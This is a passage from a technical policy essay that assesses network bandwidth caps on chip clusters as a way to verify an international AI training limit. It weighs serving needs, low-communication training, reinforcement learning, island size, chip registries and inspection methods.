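Nobody has built either version. Ansari rates networking limits inside chips as speculative, the lowest of four grades of readiness, and limits on outside network equipment as feasible in the near term. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to make such on-chip controls secure enough. New chips would then need about four more years to replace enough of the old ones. A cap that depends on new chips would therefore do little about the chips that already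 exist when a treaty takes effect.

The 1 GB/s figure is also outdated. If it applied to a whole 128-chip pod, ordinary training of a model like Llama 3.1 405B would take at least 130 times as long. But DiLoCo and its successors reduce average traffic by a factor of several hundred, which would remove most or all of that slowdown.

### How Scher and Thiergart chose their limit

Scher and Thiergart took low-communication training into account when they proposed 1 megabit per second. They started from Llama and an island of 128 H100s:

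1. **Ordinary training.** The island sends and receives 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s in each direction.
2. **Serving.** Meta reported that 16 chips could read about 5,000 tokens of prompts per second, so 128 chips might read 40,000. Seventeen bits are enough to identify any token in Llama's vocabulary, which gives 85 KB/s. Writing answers is slower and needs only about 17 KB/s.
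3. **Low-communication training.** They assumed that islands could exchange updates 100 times less often and make each update 100 times smaller. This lowers the requirement from 131 GB/s to 13.1 MB/s.
4. **The cap.** They wanted training to take about 100 times as long as normal, so they divided by roughly 100 and arrived at 125 KB/s, which is 1 megabit per second.

In this example, ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as serving. To set the cap, we divide training's bandwidth by 10,000 to allow for better training methods, then by another 100 to get the intended slowdown. The resulting cap is only about 1.5 times the serving estimate.

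Scher and Thiergart present the result as an illustration and list several weaknesses. The largest is probably that they extrapolated the serving speed from 16 chips to 128, because companies publish little about their large serving clusters. They also found that training with pipeline parallelism under this cap would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's, even with 100-fold compression.

### How much would a cap slow training today?

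The same reasoning works for any cap. Suppose ordinary training needs G times as much bandwidth as serving, low-communication methods reduce training traffic by a factor of R, and the cap is m times the serving requirement. Then, as long as the result is above 1,

slowdown ≈ G ÷ (R × m)

For the Llama example this is 1.5 million ÷ (10,000 × 1.5), or 100. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put G at only about 100,000 for DeepSeek-R1 on newer chips. The estimates differ partly because DeepSeek's model uses fewer parameters per token, so each chip processes many more tokens per second and sends and receives more text.

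The table gives orders of magnitude for a cap set exactly at the serving requirement (m = 1), the tightest that leaves serving unharmed.

| Reduction in training traffic (R) | Slowdown if G is 10^5 | Slowdown if G is 10^6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 10^3, about the most demonstrated | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 10^4, assumed by Scher and Thiergart | 10 times | 100 times |
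| 10^5 | none | 10 times |
| 10^6 | none | none |

SparseLoCo cut the data each replica sends by a factor of about 900 on a small model. Covenant-72B's participants uploaded about 2,200 times less than in ordinary training, though downloads shrank much less.

Scher and Thiergart multiplied the savings from rare exchanges by the savings from compression, a method they admitted was imprecise. The SparseLoCo tests have since shown that the two savings overlap, because updates that cover more steps are harder to compress. Their factor of 10,000 is therefore still larger than anyone has demonstrated, two years after they chose it.

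By these figures, a cap near the serving requirement would still make a large run take at least 100 times as long. If a new method reduced traffic by another factor of ten, the slowdown would fall to between 10 and 100 times, and a regulator could not lower the cap much in response without slowing serving as well.

A cap fixed in megabits per second also needs revising as chips improve. A faster island reads and writes more tokens per second, so it needs more bandwidth for the same kind of work.

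### The July 2026 test

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two rented servers, each with two A100s, joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. They recorded how much data the servers exchanged during different tasks. Aaron Scher, who had proposed the 1-megabit cap with Thiergart, supervised the project, so the test isn't independent of the proposal.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a small mixture-of-experts model were each trained further, with their weights and gradients split across all four chips. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB/s during this training, compared with about 10 KB/s when Llama 2 70B was generating text.

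They also tested whether a cap would rule out generating images and video, as Scher and Thiergart had worried it might. With one request every two seconds, generating 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images produced bandwidth peaks of about 700 KB/s. Five-second videos needed less bandwidth on average because the chips spent so long computing each one.

DiLoCo cut total training traffic roughly 100-fold, but traffic still rose to between 150 and 200 MB/s when the servers exchanged updates, more than 10,000 times the text-serving figure. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concluded that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would keep training from finishing in a reasonable time.

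That limit of 1 megabyte per second (MB/s) is eight times looser than the 1 megabit per second that Scher and Thiergart suggested. The DiLoCo run sent about 100 GB, which would take about 28 hours at 1 MB/s. The ordinary run would have moved its 10 TB in under an hour and a half at 2 GB/s, so the limit seems to have been strict enough to slow this DiLoCo run about 20-fold rather than 100-fold. The limit would slow a modern island more because its chips finish each step sooner. With the same limit and 500 steps between synchronizations, training Llama on 128 H100s would be about 260 times slower.

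The test makes the limit look easier to meet for serving than it would be in practice, because four older chips handling a light load send very little text. For a group of 72 modern chips, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that serving could take 1.4 MB/s (about 11 megabits per second), which is above their own limit and 11 times the 1-megabit cap. They suggest a default between 1 and 10 megabits per second, so a busy rack would need the higher limit they propose for owners who can show a need for it.

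Scher and Thiergart expect that compression could shrink a token to less than one bit, which would cut the rack's needs to less than 90 KB/s. That seems optimistic for text that people write. A language model's loss measures how far it can compress text. A loss of 2.2, about what Charles and colleagues reached with 4 billion parameters, corresponds to 3.2 bits per token. The rack would then need almost 290 KB/s, a little over twice the 1-megabit cap, though stronger models would compress the text further.

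Images are harder to fit under a tight cap than text. One picture every two seconds used nearly 1 MB/s, and a rack of new chips could produce many more. An operator could compress the pictures more heavily, but a busy image service would probably still need a looser cap. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting many islands to text and monitoring the others more closely.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their cluster was very unlike a real one. Its chips had no NVLink, the models fit on one or two chips, and the servers didn't use common methods for efficient serving. The software also ran on the chip owner's machines, so an inspector would have to trust the owner's reports. They describe the result as a proof of concept and call for tests on better hardware, with a wider range of tasks and real security.

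Some other evidence suggests that limits like this are practical. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that in 2026 Amodo built a prototype that limits bandwidth with separate network processors instead of the servers' own software. Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic to make its models' weights harder to steal. But limits on outgoing traffic usually cover an entire data center and don't have to stop islands inside it from exchanging data.

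### Why a chip-level cap hurts serving

Chips that serve a large model together exchange a lot of data with each other but very little with the outside world. For example, DeepSeek has described spreading the experts of its V3 and R1 models across 144 H800s for decoding, the stage in which a model writes its answer one token at a time. These chips exchange data at every mixture-of-experts layer.

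Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek calculated how far this traffic limits the speed of an answer. They assumed that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time:

1. A token goes to nine experts, eight that the model selects and one that all tokens share. Each trip there and back takes 3 bytes for each of about 7,000 activations, so a chip transfers about 6 MB per layer.
2. At 50 GB/s, the speed of DeepSeek's InfiniBand adapters, this takes 121 microseconds.
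3. The chip alternates between two batches, computing for one while it sends data for the other, so each layer takes twice as long, or 242 microseconds.
4. The model has 61 layers, so a token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds. Each user therefore gets at most 67 tokens per second.

With the 900 GB/s links in NVIDIA's GB200 racks, the ceiling rises to about 1,200 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues call that figure purely theoretical, since it assumes that computing never takes longer than sending. In practice, attention over long texts often takes most of the time. But the calculation does show how directly the links limit the speed of each answer:

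| Bandwidth per chip | Ceiling per user | Time for a 10,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 900 GB/s | about 1,200 tokens per second | 8 seconds |
| 50 GB/s | 67 tokens per second | 2.5 minutes |
| 1 GB/s | 1.4 tokens per second | 2 hours |

(The 1 GB/s row scales DeepSeek's calculation down in proportion.)

Models that reason at length before answering need this speed most, because the user has to wait while they write thousands of tokens.

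A chip-level cap may even hurt serving more than training. DeepSeek trained V3 over the same 50 GB/s adapters by sending the expert traffic while the chips computed. This works in training because a chip always has more text to process while it waits for data. In serving, a user's next token can't be started until the previous one is finished, so each transfer adds to the wait. A cap of 50 GB/s per chip would therefore have allowed DeepSeek's training run but kept its answers below 67 tokens per second.

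The damage a cap does depends on the model and the chips. A model that fits on a single chip doesn't need links between chips, and one that fits in a single server needs fewer of them. But the models governments would most want to keep in use are large, and nearly all of the newest ones are mixtures of experts.

### How large does an island have to be?

A boundary cap avoids this harm only if the whole serving group fits inside the boundary. If a link of 1 megabit per second connected the two halves of DeepSeek's group, one token could take more than an hour and a half.

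Scher and Thiergart chose 128 chips because Llama's replicas were that size in training and because large groups also serve models more efficiently. DeepSeek's 144-chip arrangement is slightly too large, but DeepSeek could use a smaller group with more experts on each chip, at some loss of speed or efficiency. This isn't a problem on newer hardware, because one Vera Rubin rack has almost twice as much memory as 144 H800s.

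The chips that process prompts also have to be on the same island as the chips that generate answers. Zhao and colleagues explain that DeepSeek uses a separate group of chips for each task. The first group sends the second a KV cache, a record of the text so far that saves the model from processing it all again. For DeepSeek-V3 this takes about 70 KB per token, compared with about 2 bytes for the token itself. The cache for a 10,000-token conversation is 700 MB, which would take more than an hour and a half to cross a 1-megabit link. When a user returns to a conversation, the stored cache has to be on the same island too, or the operator has to resend the text and compute the cache again.

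Loading a model is a larger exception. Loading Llama's weights at 1 megabit per second would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would let operators occasionally switch an island to full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending the weights to a server that the inspectors trust, which would confirm that the owner may load them.

Any tight boundary cap would hurt some uses. Climate and physics simulations often run on many servers that exchange data at every step, so they would have to fit within one island. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test such workloads. A few months before they wrote, Ansari found no quantitative analysis of caps that would stop frontier training but permit legitimate scientific computing. A treaty that promised to preserve chips for science would need separate arrangements for these users.

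### Reinforcement learning

The case for a cap depends on training and serving having very different traffic. Reinforcement learning, which developers now use to teach models to reason and to act as agents, blurs that difference. It usually starts from a model that has already been through pre-training:

1. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as a math problem or a programming job.
2. A program or another model scores the attempts.
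3. The developer adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely.
4. The chips that make the attempts receive the new weights, and the process repeats.

Generating an attempt is the same work as serving a user. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, because training adds a backward pass. But chips run at much lower utilization when generating text than when training, and developers discard many of the attempts, so generation usually takes most of the chip time.

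The traffic is also closer to serving traffic. Islands that only make attempts receive tasks and send back text and scores, and they don't need to combine gradients with other islands. The only large transfer is the new weights, which travel in one direction and can arrive some time after the update.

Prime Intellect demonstrated this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Contributors around the world generated the attempts, and a central group of machines calculated the updates and sent out new weights. At 2 bytes per parameter, one copy of the weights is 64 GB, which takes less than nine minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second. The company used a centralized cluster for the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, so the distributed method remains less tested at scale than DiLoCo.

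A cap of 1 megabit per second would still hinder reinforcement learning, because one copy of INTELLECT-2's weights would take six days to arrive, and a trillion-parameter model at 1 byte per parameter would take about three months. How well the cap works therefore depends on the rules for loading models. If inspectors confirm which weights enter each island, they can notice that an island supposedly serving an old model keeps receiving new versions of it.

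Computing the updates can also slow the run. If one island computes them all, its speed limits the whole run, however many other islands make attempts. If several islands share the work, they have to exchange gradients again, and the cap slows them as it would in pre-training.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that caps may not be effective against reinforcement learning, which they didn't test. They say the same of LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights and so has far fewer gradients to exchange. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern about synthetic data. If developers come to use most of their compute to write training text with existing models, a cap won't affect most of that work.

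How much this matters depends on how developers divide their compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning, which they seldom publish. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as pre-training. DeepSeek reported at the end of 2025 that post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, had used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training for its V3.2 model. Reinforcement learning's share has probably grown since then.

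If reinforcement learning takes half of a frontier developer's compute, a cap that stopped only pre-training would not limit a large part of how models improve. Parties to a treaty could keep making their existing models more capable through reinforcement learning. The cap would still prevent them from pre-training a larger model to start from, which may matter more in the long run.

### Do better algorithms make caps pointless?

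*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a system for pausing AI development worldwide, takes the most skeptical view. It grants that limits on networking may bring modest benefits at first, especially limits on data-center equipment, which governments could introduce quickly. But it argues that their long-term value is "increasingly questionable" because Google DeepMind has trained models with about 100 times less bandwidth. It recommends networking limits only alongside measures that track or limit total compute.

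A 100-fold reduction is enough to defeat a cap of 1 GB/s or a mild cap on a data center's network. But it is far less than the 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold reduction needed to train at full speed under a cap close to the serving requirement. So the objection is strong against the early proposals and weaker against a cap of a few megabits per second.

Low-communication methods could improve quickly. Researchers have developed them mostly to save money or to pool scattered chips, over links hundreds of times faster than these caps allow. Nobody has had much reason to find out what is possible at 1 megabit per second, but a government bound by a treaty might. Scher and Thiergart also worry that a country could use AI systems to improve distributed training. They think better methods are unlikely to close the gap between gradients and text entirely, but they expect that the limits would have to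 change over time.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin defend caps by arguing that a 100-fold slowdown is prohibitive even if training remains possible. Engineers would need only a couple of weeks to install the basic software, which doesn't reveal anyone's code or data or interfere with other forms of monitoring. They cite Rahman (2026), who used a simulator to study how distributed training affects such policies, including whether a treaty could leave chips with ordinary internet links unmonitored.

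The low cost of a cap is a good reason to adopt one, but not to rely on it. A cap in network equipment is also easy to reverse. Scher and Thiergart see some benefit in this, because the parties could allow large runs again once they knew how to conduct them safely. But a country that decided to leave the treaty could restore its clusters just as easily.

### What else a cap would need

Most proposals treat networking limits as one measure among several. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have the countries that make advanced chips require networking limits and location checks, which would support an audited registry of chips. CNAS likewise says that controls built into chips would need a way to track who owns them and inspections to detect tampering. In the United States, the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI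 Chips* lists fixed sets and bandwidth limits among features that could make exported chips less useful for prohibited purposes.

Registration matters because a cap restrains only the chips that inspectors know about. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a system in which each chip would receive a cryptographic identity at the factory, and a central registry would record its owner, location, declared use and every later transfer. Auditors would compare these records with the chips they found in data centers. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, progress in decentralized training would weaken limits on cluster size the most, and would weaken licensing and location checks less. A registry would therefore keep much of its value even if a cap failed.

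Limits on island size are harder to reconcile with serving. They would have to account for speed as well as memory. A 72-chip Vera Rubin rack could perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 18 days. For the same run to take a full year, an island could have only about four of these chips, but serving a large model well takes dozens.

At that threshold, no limit on island size works on its own, because an island large enough to serve the best models efficiently can also train a prohibited model within weeks or months. A higher threshold would be much easier to enforce this way. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take one rack about five years, so a tight cap and a limit of one rack per island would keep it from finishing in a useful time.

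A treaty with a low threshold therefore needs a way to check what happens inside each island. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes chips that count their own operations and stop or slow down when they reach a licensed quota. But a quota large enough for years of serving would also allow a substantial training run, so inspectors would still have to distinguish serving from training. Ansari finds that metering inside chips still needs research and has no working prototype.

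Inspectors could instead use network taps, which record what enters and leaves an island. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe one version in which a separate cluster reruns some of the logged requests and checks that the declared model gives the same answers. Taps could detect things that a cap misses, such as whether an island is serving the old model or a newly trained one, but they are more complicated and expose more of the owner's data. Physical inspection, which Ansari considers ready to use today, can confirm how many chips an island has and how they are connected, but not what they are computing.
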